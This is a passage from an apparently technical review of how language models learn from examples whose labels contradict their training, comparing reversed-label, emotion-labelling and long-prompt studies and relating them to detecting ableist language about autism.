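With 16 examples, 8 unnecessary directions and ‖s‖² = 1, the additional error is 0.5 when the labels are clean and 1.0 when σ² = 1. The second simplified model is a classifier whose size is measured by its number of attention heads (components that determine which parts of the prompt affect the answer). Its smaller version also takes in less irrelevant variation than the larger one, and half as much if only 2 of 8 features matter.

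This is a plausible account of why random mistakes in the labels harm large models more. It does not explain override, because a complete reversal is a perfectly consistent rule and contains no random error. In the weighted-sum model, the prediction for a new input x is proportional to

(1/M) × Σ yᵢ xᵢᵀUx

where U is a matrix that training has fixed. Changing every label yᵢ to −yᵢ changes the prediction to exactly its opposite, whatever the rank, so the smallest model follows a complete reversal as faithfully as the largest. In the classifier, the best solution pairs each attention head with an opposite one. Reversing all the labels merely exchanges the two members of each pair, and the output stays the same at either size. One simplified model always follows a complete reversal and the other never does, so neither reproduces the difference between small and large models.

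Shi and colleagues also tested Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on five two-label tasks, using 16 examples per prompt and 1,000 test prompts per dataset. As they reversed more labels, the larger models' accuracy fell further, while the smaller models' accuracy stayed flat and was seldom worse than guessing. The pattern was similar or stronger in base models, which had no instruction tuning. These results, from models that anyone can download, support what Wei and colleagues had observed.

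The researchers also added an irrelevant sentence to each film review and measured attention in the last layer of two Llama 2 models. The 13-billion-parameter model attended mostly to the review, while the 70-billion-parameter model attended to both sentences. This fits the idea that larger models take in more of the prompt, but the test compared only two models on 100 prompts.

### An "override rate" that can only be zero

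Krishna Kumar (2025) makes the strongest claim about small models, concluding in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* that they cannot learn reversed labels. The study tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma, on eight tasks, with up to eight examples per prompt. Krishna Kumar reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every condition.

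The formula for that rate is

P(answer = true label and answer = reversed label)

The override rate of zero follows from its definition and would be the same for any model, because no answer can equal both the true label and the reversed label. In a two-label task, for example, if the true label of a review is "positive", the reversed label is "negative". Even a model that followed every reversed example perfectly would have an override rate of zero. The same is true of the tasks with three or four labels, because Krishna Kumar moved every label to a different one.

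The paper's introduction describes the rate differently, as the share of answers that are correct under the reversed labels. For the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1 8B, that share was 52.6% on one set of film reviews and 51.6% on another. In a two-label task, every valid answer matches either the examples or the true labels, although Krishna Kumar interprets such results as incoherent answers that satisfy neither. A share near half could mean partial override or guessing.

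The accuracy figures are more useful. This table shows them for two versions of Llama-3.1 8B on the five two-label datasets, with no examples, with eight correct examples, and with eight reversed ones.

| Task | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 90.5 → 91.9 → 37.4 | 90.4 → 92.5 → 47.4 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 77.2 → 92.2 → 41.1 | 92.4 → 93.7 → 48.4 |
| Hate speech | 40.5 → 75.2 → 34.6 | 66.4 → 66.8 → 53.7 |
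| Duplicate questions | 40.3 → 77.3 → 60.1 | 40.6 → 78.4 → 71.6 |
| Paraphrases | 66.0 → 71.1 → 54.4 | 69.2 → 64.6 → 44.7 |

On SST-2, the base model scored above 90% without examples and 37.4% with reversed labels. By the formula for partial following, it followed the reversal on about 65% of the reviews. This is good evidence that a model with 8 billion parameters can override a strong prior association most of the time, contrary to the paper's conclusion. The base model also followed reversed labels more often than the instruction-tuned model did on four of the five datasets, which agrees with the results for PaLM and Flan-PaLM.

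A score below 50% does not always indicate override. With reversed examples, four of the eight models scored below 50% on hate speech, but three of those four had also scored below 50% with no examples. Only Gemma-3 12B fell from above chance (62.8%) to below it (43.1%).

The tendency to follow the examples also did not rise steadily with size. With eight reversed examples, Gemma-3 still scored 66.9% on SST-2 at 1 billion parameters, 81.6% at 4 billion and 63.0% at 12 billion. The 4-billion-parameter version's accuracy hardly changed from its usual level.

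Eight examples may also be too few to show what these models can do. The base Llama model scored 66.4% on SST-2 with four reversed examples and 37.4% with eight, so its accuracy was still falling steeply when the experiment stopped. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a model needed substantially more examples to learn reversed sentiment labels than to adopt a persona.

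### Newer results for small and large models

Models with only about 1 billion parameters can learn something from reversed labels. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, tested seven such models on 16 datasets, including some for hate speech and sentiment. They reversed the labels in both the examples and the scoring key, so following the examples raised a model's score. All the models scored higher with reversed examples than with no examples.

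But examples can improve accuracy in this way and still fall well short of overriding the model's prior association. A model that is 80% accurate with the normal labels starts at 20% when they are reversed. If examples raise its accuracy by 25 points, to 45%, it still gives the answer from its prior association more than half the time. Wang, Tse and Zhu report the gain but not whether the models passed 50%.

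Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this more directly in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, which compared Mistral 7B with Llama-3.3 70B on three collections of political texts. For each text, they selected the 8 to 20 most similar labelled examples. They then swapped two of the labels, such as "protest" and "rally", and left the others unchanged. They counted how often a model that had given a text one of these two labels before the swap gave it the other afterwards.

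Mistral moved 44% to 70% of these answers, depending on the dataset, and Llama moved 66% to 91%. Size helped, in other words, but the smaller model also changed its answer in a large share of cases. (Both moved fewer when the prompt also contained written definitions.)

Two features of the experiment probably made it easier to follow the examples than in a typical prompt. The examples closely resembled the text being labelled, so a model could do well by copying the label of the most similar one. The "previous" answers also came from prompts with correctly labelled examples, so some may have depended on those examples rather than on a prior association, leaving less to override. Even so, the results strongly suggest that models of this size can follow labels that contradict the usual meanings.

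### From reversed reviews to "deficit"

The four models in *Beyond Keywords* had 7 to 9 billion parameters, about the size of the smallest PaLM and of several models that Krishna Kumar tested. Results with reversed labels suggest that models of this size sometimes follow contradictory examples, but how often varies widely between models and tasks. If the four models kept calling "deficit" language acceptable after seeing 58 examples to the contrary, that result would be rather poor for their size but not unusual.

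The comparison is limited because swapping labels cannot turn a model's usual judgements about autism into the annotators' judgements. To match the annotators, the model would have to flag more "deficit" sentences but fewer in which people call themselves "aspie".

Rules more complicated than a swap seem harder to follow. Krishna Kumar also rotated the labels of four news topics, so that world news became "sports", sports became "business" and so on. The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1 8B gave the rotated label for only 20.8% of articles, less than the 25% it would get by guessing, and the original label for 43.9%. The model saw only eight examples, about two per topic, which may explain part of the failure.

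In another respect the autism task may be easier. Many people hold, and have written, that "deficit" language is ableist, and that view may well appear in a model's training data. Calling a glowing review "negative", by contrast, contradicts the meaning of the word. The prior association the model has to override could therefore be weaker than the one between praise and "positive", but nobody has measured either in a way that would allow a comparison.

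Another difference is that Wei and colleagues used equal numbers of each label, whereas about 87% of the labels in the 2026 autism study's example sets were "not ableist", if those sets were like the rest of the data. One of Liu's models, with 8 billion parameters, got 86% of answers right when the labels were balanced, but only 42% when a similar proportion of the examples, seven out of eight, had the wrong label. The effect may be smaller in the autism study because Liu used very simple tasks and models without instruction tuning. Still, a small model might label a "deficit" sentence "not ableist" partly because most of the examples in its prompt had that label, whatever it associates with the word.

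A study of images comes closer to the structure of the autism task. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used ordinary pictures alongside pictures that contradict what models have learned, such as a peacock with three legs. A model often answers "2" when asked how many of the peacock's legs are visible. The prompts mixed examples of both kinds where possible, so swapping labels would not work and the model had to rely on the picture instead of its knowledge of the animal.

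With 16 examples, accuracy on the contradictory pictures rose by 27.2 points in a model with 235 billion parameters and by 15.1 points in one with 32 billion, while accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters gained less, and their gains were less specific to the contradictory pictures. Size therefore appears to matter even when the labels contradict a model's associations in only some cases. But a model can count the legs in a picture, whereas a sentence that calls autism a deficit does not contain the reasons someone might object to it. Wang, Wu and colleagues also found that examples did not reliably improve counting when the model was bad at it, which suggests that examples mainly bring out abilities a model already has.

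For text, the closest comparison is with toxicity labels, where people's judgements contradict a model's on some messages and agree with them on others. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) retested nine models, ranging from 7 to 671 billion parameters, on messages they had labelled wrongly when the prompt had no examples. Adding definitions, examples or both to the prompt corrected 34.8% of the errors. Errors that a model had made with high stated confidence were especially likely to remain.

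The share of earlier errors that a new prompt corrects should be reported with the share of correct answers it makes wrong, because a model choosing between two labels at random would correct about half of its earlier errors and get about half of its correct answers wrong. Casanova and colleagues measured both shares, but the autism studies report neither.

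## Whether adding more examples keeps helping

Two studies of reversed labels seem to conflict on whether a long enough prompt can override what a model learned in training. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, filled the context windows of models with up to 70 billion parameters. The models predicted reversed labels better than chance but remained less confident about them than about normal labels. Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, gave hundreds of examples or more to a Gemini model with a much longer context window. Its accuracy with reversed sentiment labels came close to its accuracy with normal ones.

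If even a full prompt leaves part of a prior association in place, the small models in the autism studies might keep accepting "deficit" language however many examples they receive. If enough examples eventually override it, 58 examples may have been too few.

### Confidence levelled off in full prompts

Kossen and colleagues tested open models from the Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon families on nine classification tasks, including identifying hate speech in sentences from a white supremacist forum.

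Researchers usually test a few fixed numbers of examples, but Kossen and colleagues tested every number from zero to as many as would fit in the prompt. One pass through a full prompt gave all these results, because a model processing a prompt predicts each token from the tokens before it, including the label of each example. Its prediction for the 40th label is therefore made after 39 labelled examples. For reversed labels, the researchers averaged the results over 100 random sets of examples.

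The maximum number of examples that fit in a prompt was small by current standards. Llama 2 can take in 4,096 tokens, or about 136 examples if each is 30 tokens long. The first Llama models and Falcon can take in 2,048 tokens, or about 68 examples.

The researchers measured accuracy and also how sure the models were. One of their measures was entropy, which shows how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible labels:

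H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the probability of each label. With two labels, H is 0 if the model is certain and 0.69 if it gives each label 50%.

With reversed labels, the large models' accuracy was well above chance on both hate speech and film reviews, but entropy levelled off at a higher value than with normal labels. The table shows how much higher it still was when the prompt was full.

| Model | Film reviews | Hate speech | Financial news |
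|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.40 |

If a model in a two-label task gives the correct label a probability of 95% when the labels are normal, an extra 0.26 of entropy would lower that to about 83%. A moderation tool that outputs the more likely label would give the same answer in both cases.

The gap did not shrink steadily as models got larger. The largest model had the smallest gap on film reviews but the widest on hate speech. A small gap can mean that a model had low confidence even with normal labels, so the 7-billion-parameter model's gap of 0.10 on hate speech doesn't show that it followed reversed labels especially well.

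Kossen and colleagues conclude that what models learn in pretraining has "a lasting effect that cannot be surmounted by in-context observations". They present this as evidence against Wei and colleagues' claim that large models can override prior associations. I think the two groups disagree less than they appear to, because they apply different standards for what counts as overriding.

Wei and colleagues counted the answers that models gave, while Kossen and colleagues compared models with an idealised learner that eventually follows any consistent set of labels with equal confidence. Judged by their answers, which are what matter to a forum's moderators, the large models in both studies often overrode their associations.

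In another experiment, models learned arbitrary labels such as "A" and "B" more slowly than normal labels but faster than reversed ones, and it made no difference which letter stood for which class. The researchers also asked models which of two of the paper's authors had written a private message, a task that no training data could contain. All but one model did better than guessing. As in Wei and colleagues' experiments, new pairings seem to be hard to learn mainly when they contradict training.

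Kossen and colleagues also repeated Min and colleagues' experiment with random labels and found that the labels hurt performance more than first reported. This was partly because the damage grew with the number of examples, and Min and colleagues had mostly used 16. On hate speech, random labels in a full prompt typically cut the probability that Llama 2 70B assigned to the correct label by nearly 30%. Labels therefore matter more in long prompts than early results suggested, which is mildly encouraging for teaching a model by example.

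The researchers told the models about the reversal by putting one of three sentences before the examples, such as an explanation that "negative" meant positive and "positive" meant negative. Some of these sentences improved the answers when there were few examples, but none had any advantage in long prompts. Performance sometimes dipped at lengths in between, as if the effect of the sentence had worn off.

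### Why the two results differ

The choice of task does not explain the disagreement. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, by Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, uses Agarwal and colleagues' reversed-label task, which it describes as sentences of financial news with the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" given new meanings. Kossen and colleagues used the same collection of sentences and moved every label one place along, so that negative news became "neutral", neutral news "positive" and positive news "negative". This is harder to learn than swapping "positive" and "negative", because "neutral" changes its meaning too.

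Prompt length is the most obvious difference. At 30 tokens each, 1,000 examples need 30,000 tokens, more than seven times what Llama 2 can accept. Kossen and colleagues note that they could not add more examples, and they count this as a limitation of in-context learning itself. That was fair in 2023, but their curves end before the most interesting part of Agarwal and colleagues' curves.

The models also differ. Gemini is a newer commercial model of undisclosed size, and Kossen and colleagues did not test any model trained on human feedback, the step that usually turns a language model into a chat assistant. Further training can make override either harder or easier, as the results for Flan-PaLM and text-davinci-002 showed, so the effect of this difference is unclear.

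The two headline results may not conflict, because a model can have close to normal accuracy and still be less confident than normal. If it gives the correct label a probability of 95% with normal labels and 83% with reversed labels on every sentence, its accuracy is perfect in both cases, but its confidence is lower with reversed labels.

Comparing the two papers cannot separate these three explanations, because the papers differ in all three factors. Separating them would require testing one long-context model at every prompt length from a few examples to thousands, and reporting both measures.

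Results for small models are less encouraging than the Gemini result. In Bigelow and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1 8B, which is about the size of the models in *Beyond Keywords*, needed many more examples for reversed labels than for a persona. Krishna Kumar cites work from 2024 in which small models struggled with reversed labels even after hundreds of examples. But Wang, Tse and Zhu found that some of their models, which had only about 1 billion parameters, gained more from reversed examples as the number of examples grew.

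The difficulty of the task probably matters too. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports a test in which a model had to work out whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, then answer "No" if it does. With examples alone, the model did very badly. It had to reason through several steps before it could apply the reversed label, whereas the sentiment of a sentence about company profits is usually obvious.

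### Examples as accumulating evidence

We can think of each example in a long prompt as evidence about which rule applies. The model's prior association gives the starting odds, and each example that contradicts it shifts those odds a little. The model's answer changes when the odds pass 1 to 1.

A toy calculation with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that a sentence calling autism a deficit is "acceptable", and each flagged example multiplies the odds against "acceptable" by 1.2. After N examples, the odds in favour of "acceptable" are

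99 / 1.2ᴺ

The odds become better than even at the 26th example, because 1.2 to the power of 25 is about 95 and 1.2 to the power of 26 is about 114.

Now suppose that later examples add less than earlier ones, so that the evidence grows only with the square root of their number. The odds become

99 / 1.2^√N

and √N has to reach about 25.2, which takes about 640 examples. The table shows the probability of "ableist" under each assumption.

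| Flagged examples | Every example counts equally | Evidence grows with the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 14 | 11% | 2% |
| 26 | 54% | 3% |
| 58 | 99.7% | 4% |
| 283 | almost 100% | 18% |
| 640 | almost 100% | 50% |

With 58 examples, the invented model is either nearly certain that the sentence is ableist or nearly certain that it is not. So even if all 58 examples in *Beyond Keywords* reached the models, the models' failure would not show that more examples could never work. But 640 examples of 30 tokens each need 19,200 tokens, more than twice the 8,192 that Llama-3 8B can accept, so if evidence accumulated this slowly, that model would reach its limit long before it changed its answer.

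The strength of the prior association matters a great deal when evidence grows with the square root of the number of examples. If the odds start at 9 to 1 instead of 99 to 1, the examples outweigh the prior association after about 145 examples in this case, and after 13 when they all count equally.

Bigelow and colleagues fitted a general version of this account to real models. Leaving out a term for a second method of control, which I describe below, their formula is

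ln(odds of the new rule) = b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the logarithm of the starting odds, which is negative when training favours the old rule. γ is the weight of an example, and α is the rate at which further examples lose force. If α is 0, every example counts equally, and if α is 0.5, the evidence grows with the square root. Setting the left-hand side to 0 gives the number of examples at which the new rule becomes the likelier one:

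N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

In the toy model, b = −4.6 and γ = 0.18. The crossover point is extremely sensitive to α. With α = 0.75, reaching the crossover would take about 400,000 examples.

The main experiments used Llama-3.1 8B, prompts with up to 128 examples, and yes-or-no questions that a particular persona, such as someone who believes that life has no meaning, would answer predictably. Answers changed slowly at first, then quickly around the crossover, then hardly at all. The formula's predictions correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.98 on data left out of the fitting and at 0.96 on reversed sentiment labels. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama began to match the personas after only a few examples.

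These correlations are impressive, but they reflect how well the formula predicted the combined effect of adding examples and changing the model's internal activations to push it towards or away from each rule. The researchers also fitted the formula to averages over many prompts, so it gives little information about a particular sentence. A formula with four adjustable numbers can fit an S-shaped curve well without correctly describing what happens inside the model.

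Under the formula, the odds also keep growing as examples are added, so confidence eventually matches the normal level. Kossen and colleagues infer the opposite from their flat curves, but slow growth looks flat over a short range. In the square-root version of the toy calculation, going from 58 examples to 100 raises the probability of "ableist" only from 4% to 6%, and a researcher whose prompt was full at 100 could easily report a plateau. Flat curves in prompts of about a hundred examples are therefore weak evidence of a permanent limit, and a fit to prompts with at most 128 examples is equally weak evidence against one.

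The formula also assumes that the model already has some version of the new rule to move towards, and that every label supports that rule. The second assumption may fail for autism, because AUTALIC exempts some sentences with clinical language depending on who is speaking. If a model does not notice the speaker, each exempted sentence counts as evidence for the old rule and cancels out a flagged one.

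### Unrelated, repetitive and badly placed examples

Most of the sentences in the autism studies' example sets had nothing to do with deficit language, and they may dilute the examples that do. The toy calculation can include this dilution by assuming that the loss of force depends on the total number of examples, while only the relevant ones provide evidence. With 58 relevant examples among 284, the probability of "ableist" is then 2% instead of 4%, and at the same ratio the crossover takes about 15,000 examples in total. This assumption may overstate the dilution.

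In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest why adding examples may stop helping. A model combines the examples in a prompt through attention, which works like a weighted average, so each example tends to get less weight as more are added. Once the prompt has enough examples to identify the task, further ones are mostly redundant and may take weight away from the useful ones.

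Upasani and colleagues used normal labels and a dataset that sorts requests into 77 kinds. Llama-3.1 8B improved until the prompt contained about 50 to 70 examples of each kind, or 3,850 to 5,390 in total, and then levelled off. Llama-3.3 70B did better with small and moderate numbers of examples, but its accuracy dropped at the largest number and the smaller model caught up. They did not test the attention explanation directly, and they describe results from this single dataset as preliminary.

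The number of examples after which gains fade depends heavily on the task. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), which used language models to detect illicit promotion, found that gains mostly faded after 16 to 32 examples when there were two labels, but that models were still improving at 128 when there were more. Detecting ableism is also a two-label task, but this result does not show that 58 or 283 examples are enough to override an association. A model that already labels most texts as people do only needs enough examples to identify the task, and gains may not level off as early when the examples have to change how it labels them.

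How examples are chosen can matter as much as how many are used. With only 77 examples in total, Upasani and colleagues got their best result by selecting the ones most similar to the text. With larger numbers, random selection worked better, apparently because similar examples repeated one another. For a forum's moderation tool, this suggests retrieving a few dozen labelled sentences for each new post instead of sending the same long file every time. The prompt for a post that calls autism a deficit would then contain mostly examples of deficit language that people had already judged. Mishra and colleagues found high rates of override with 8 to 20 similar examples per text, which is consistent with this approach.

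Using only flagged sentences as examples would be a mistake, though. When all eight examples had the same label, Liu's models copied it, and doubling the number to 16 did not help the one model he tested with that many. Harmless sentences also show the model what not to flag.

The order of the examples also matters. Kossen and colleagues gave models a run of normally labelled examples followed by an equal run of reversed ones, then tried the opposite order, and then alternated the two. An ideal learner would make the same predictions each time, but the models favoured whichever labels came last. In Upasani and colleagues' experiments, where all the labels were consistent, shuffling the examples changed Llama-3.1 8B's accuracy by 2 to 3 points. In a mixed file about autism, the flagged "deficit" sentences would probably have more effect near the end than near the beginning.

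Examples that override what a model knows can also make it less accurate on ordinary cases. In the experiments with altered pictures, Wang, Wu and colleagues found that 16 examples raised large models' accuracy at counting legs by about 30 points when the animals had the wrong number, but lowered it by 6 to 7 points for ordinary animals. The examples made the models rely less on what they knew, even where it was right. Larger models continued to improve between 16 and 32 examples. The small models gave much the same answers even when the researchers shuffled the labels, so the number of examples may not have been their main obstacle.

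### Newer models and rules that contradict training

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test of whether models can learn from a prompt. Experts wrote 500 long texts containing material that models could not have learned in training, with 1,899 tasks based on them. Some texts describe purely invented things, such as the legal system of a fictional country. Others cover niche or very recent subjects. A third group contradicts what models already know by altering real content, such as a scientific definition or a historical event.

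Ten leading models of late 2025 solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. A model without access to the texts solved less than 1%, which confirms that the tasks depend on them. Models ignored relevant material in 55% to 66% of their failed answers, depending on the model, and misapplied it in 60% to 66%. Many failed answers contained both errors.

These figures make the models look worse than they are, because a task counts as solved only if the answer meets every requirement, and tasks have 16.6 requirements on average. If a model met each requirement independently 92% of the time, it would solve about a quarter of such tasks, which is roughly GPT-5.1's score. The models are also about a year old, so the 2025 results don't show the limit of what current models can do. Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page, which draws on the benchmark's public leaderboard, may have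 newer scores.

Two comparisons within CL-bench bear on labelled examples. Models did about 6 points worse when they had to infer a pattern from data than when the text stated the rules. Labelled examples also require a model to infer a rule, so this fits the idea that examples are harder to learn from than stated rules. But the texts in the data category were also the longest on average, and all the models Dou and colleagues examined for length did worse on longer inputs, so length may account for part of the difference. On legal tasks, models did much better at applying explicit provisions than at giving advice, which calls for judgement about a complicated situation. Deciding whether a remark about autism is ableist is more like giving legal advice.

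CL-bench is nevertheless poor evidence about whether examples can override a model's training. Its scores do not separate texts that contradict training from texts that are merely new, and it contains very little teaching by example. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026), a follow-up study, traced about 17,500 requirements back to the texts and tasks. It found that 71.6% came from explicit statements and only 2.0% from implicit examples. The study also tried twelve methods of improving on a prompt that simply contained the full text, but they helped little.

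None of these tests, on reversed labels or on CL-bench, uses language about autism. With Kossen and colleagues' method, such a test would take little compute for any model that people can download. A researcher could shuffle a file of labelled sentences many times, run the model once on each version, and record the probability it gives to "ableist" whenever it reaches a sentence that calls autism a deficit. Averaging over the shuffles would show how that probability changes from no examples to a full prompt. The published studies recorded only a 0 or a 1 for each sentence, which would hide a rise from 1% to 40% because the likelier answer stays the same. Such a rise would be a strong sign that the examples were working and that a longer prompt was worth trying.

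## Emotion and morality labels, with the answer already in the prompt

Most of the reversed-label experiments used tasks on which people largely agree, such as whether a film review is positive. Naming the emotions in a social media post is closer to judging ableism, because reasonable people often disagree on both. *Emo Pillars* (2025) cites a Cohen's kappa of only 0.293 among the people who labelled GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments, and reports 0.365 for its own three annotators. Agreement on AUTALIC was similarly low.

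Chochlakis and colleagues studied how closely models keep to their prior associations when labelling emotion and morality. In their most demanding test, the prompt already contains the label that people gave to the text the model has to judge.

### How closely answers followed the prior association

In *The Strong Pull of Prior Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024) tested models on tweets from SemEval and Reddit comments from GoEmotions. The models chose from 11 emotions for the tweets and 7 groups of emotions for the Reddit comments, and a post could express several emotions or none. The main comparison covered Gemma 7B, OLMo 7B, Llama 2 13B and 70B, and GPT-3.5.

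To measure the prior association, the researchers mostly used prompts with random labels. They took real posts as examples and gave each one the labels of some other post. With such a prompt, the answers come mainly from the model's training. The researchers then supplied the correct labels and checked whether the new answers were closer to the old ones or to the human labels:

pull = similarity to answers given with random labels − similarity to human labels

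A positive pull means the model's answers resemble its prior association more than the human standard in its prompt. One of the similarity measures was F1, pooled over all the emotions. F1 can compare any two sets of answers, because swapping them only swaps precision and recall, which leaves F1 unchanged.

The appendix has detailed figures for Llama 2 70B on the Reddit comments.

| Examples with correct labels | Similarity to answers given with random labels | Similarity to human labels | Pull |
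|---|---|---|---|
| 5, chosen at random | 0.539 | 0.312 | 0.227 |
| 15, chosen at random | 0.585 | 0.341 | 0.244 |
| 25, chosen at random | 0.521 | 0.337 | 0.184 |
| 25, most similar to the post | 0.445 | 0.445 | 0 |

Correct labels hardly helped when the examples were chosen at random. With 25 correctly labelled examples, the model matched the human labels no better (0.337) than it did with random labels (0.342). Answers from two different sets of 15 correctly labelled examples had a similarity of 0.594, barely higher than their similarity to the answers given with random labels.

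In the last row, where the researchers selected the 25 examples most similar to each post, the pull toward the model's prior association disappeared. This supports having a moderation tool retrieve similar cases for each new sentence. On the tweets, however, GPT-3.5 stayed closer to its prior association even with 85 similar examples.

Chochlakis and colleagues found that prior associations had a stronger pull on the answers of larger models. The pull was stronger in Llama 2 70B than in the 13B version and very strong in GPT-3.5, and only smaller models ever gave answers closer to the human labels than to their prior associations. Wei and colleagues had found the opposite with reversed labels, where larger models followed the examples better. The difference between the tasks may explain this, because no rule as simple as swapping labels would make a model apply "joy" the way a particular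 group of annotators does.

Part of the size effect may also come from how it was measured. Larger models' answers to prompts with random labels varied less from one prompt to the next, and a model with steadier answers will give more similar answers whatever the examples contain. The two Llama models are the only pair that differ mainly in size.

Demux, a much smaller model trained on the human labels, beat every large model, scoring over 50% higher on the Reddit comments, so the labels were not simply noise. The format was not too difficult either, because GPT-3.5 could follow labels that matched its prior associations. When the researchers replaced the human labels in the prompt with GPT-3.5's own earlier answers, it scored almost twice as high against those answers as it usually did against the human labels.

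### Could majority labels be too inconsistent to follow?

Datasets like these usually combine several people's labels by majority vote. The majority may be made up of different annotators on different posts, so the combined labels may not follow any one person's standard. Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors*, tested whether this inconsistency leads models to disregard the labels. They kept the example texts the same and supplied either the majority's labels or one annotator's. With 45 examples, models usually matched individual annotators better than the majority, and they often did best with annotators with unusual views.

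In a collection of Reddit comments labelled for moral concerns, one annotator tended to choose "authority" whenever a comment mentioned an authority figure. Models that can learn a consistent rule from examples should learn this one. When the labels in the prompt were correct instead of random, the models' F1 on "authority" rose in 11 of 12 tests, by about 0.11 on average. This is modest evidence that they learned the rule, because F1 on "equality", a label for which the researchers had noticed no such habit, also rose in 9 of 12 tests, by about 0.05. The annotator also used "authority" unusually often, so a model could have raised its F1 by choosing that label more often in general.

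Inconsistent voting probably explains little of the failure on autism. In *Beyond Keywords*, Rizvi and colleagues chose example sentences on which the annotators in the relevant group agreed perfectly. In *Annotator Positionality as Signal*, Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2026) did the same for their 283 examples. Chochlakis and colleagues conclude that majority voting accounts for only part of the gap on emotion and morality.

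### The label-in-a-haystack test

An ordinary few-shot prompt requires a model to generalise from some texts to another. Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Humans Hallucinate Too*, removed this step by including the text to be judged among the examples, together with a label. An invented prompt shows the idea:

```
Name the emotions in each post: anger, fear, joy, sadness.

Post: My train was cancelled again.
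Emotions: joy

Post: We won the final!
Emotions: joy

Post: My train was cancelled again.
Emotions:
```

The procedure has four steps.

1. The researchers put the text and a candidate label at the start of the prompt, as the first example.
2. They add other labelled examples, for a total of between 5 and 75.
3. They present the text again without its label. The instruction is to classify emotions, and it does not mention copying.
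4. They compare the model's answer with the label in the prompt. If the two differ, they treat the label as suspect and may replace it with the model's answer.

If the prompt gives the label "joy" and the model answers "anger", the model has not followed a label it only needed to copy. The researchers ran the test with the human label and again with a random one, using the tweets, the Reddit comments and the moral concerns dataset. They tested versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3. The model they call GPT-4o was the smaller GPT-4o mini.

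Departures from the human labels were uncommon. The researchers give detailed figures for GPT-4o mini with 25 examples, using an F1 score for each label to measure how well the model reproduced it. On the tweets, F1 ranged from 0.87 for "trust" to 1.00 for "surprise" and averaged 0.96. It averaged 0.94 for the Reddit comments and 0.96 for the moral concerns. An F1 of 0.95 means roughly one wrong label in twenty, so the model would depart from the human labels on about one in ten posts with two emotions.

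On the tweets, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B copied random labels far less often than human ones. When the prompt gave an item a random label, their answers were closer to the human label, even though the prompt did not contain it. Less capable models copied both kinds of label more readily. The contrast was weaker on the Reddit comments, and on moral concerns even GPT-3.5 did not clearly distinguish human labels from random ones.

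When the researchers moved the labelled item to the end of the examples, immediately before the question, the results hardly changed. The label's distance from the question therefore can't explain the departures.

### Did the model fail, or was the label wrong?

A model that departs from the label in the prompt may have failed to use the prompt. Or it may have used the prompt sensibly, because the instruction was to classify the post and the label was a mistake. Most of the other examples had reasonable labels, so even a model that learned entirely from them might reject one that did not fit.

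Chochlakis and colleagues favour the view that the labels were often wrong, and their best evidence is a set of human judgements. Six raters judged whether a dataset's label made sense under some reasonable interpretation of the post. When a model's answer differed from the label, the raters also chose between the two without knowing which was which.

| Model and posts | Labels judged reasonable when the model copied them | Labels judged reasonable when the model departed from them | Raters preferred the model's answer |
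|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, tweets | 25 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 41 of 56 |
| GPT-4o mini, tweets | 42 of 60 | 12 of 39 | 31 of 39 |
| GPT-4o mini, Reddit | 28 of 37 | 6 of 23 | 25 of 26 |
| GPT-3.5, tweets | 23 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 38 of 60 |
| Llama 3 70B, tweets | 19 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 26 of 38 |

The raters accepted 83% of the labels GPT-4 copied but only 13% of those it rejected. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B were much worse at telling reasonable labels from unreasonable ones, and about half of the labels they rejected were reasonable. GPT-4o mini was in between. The raters accepted nearly a third of the labels it rejected on the tweets, so its rejection of a label is a reason to check the label but not to overwrite it.

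The raters did not show the same preference for ordinary few-shot answers, where the item's own label was absent from the prompt. They preferred GPT-4's answer to the human label in 28 of 60 cases and GPT-3.5's in 33 of 60. An ordinary disagreement is therefore weak evidence about whether the model or the label is wrong. It is much better evidence against the label when a capable model disagrees with a label that is in its prompt.

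The six raters were colleagues of the researchers, all male students aged 20 to 28. They may be adequate judges of whether a tweet sounds angry, but "reasonable" here reflects only their judgment.

The researchers also trained Demux on the corrected labels, but the results only weakly support the corrections. On the tweets, its F1 rose from 0.689 to 0.692 when they corrected the whole dataset, including the labels they used for scoring. When they corrected only the training labels and scored against the originals, F1 fell to 0.680.

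Two other results suggest that the capable models did not reject every opinion that differed from their own. They copied individual annotators' labels at similarly high rates, even where the annotators disagreed a lot with one another, and they rejected majority labels more often.

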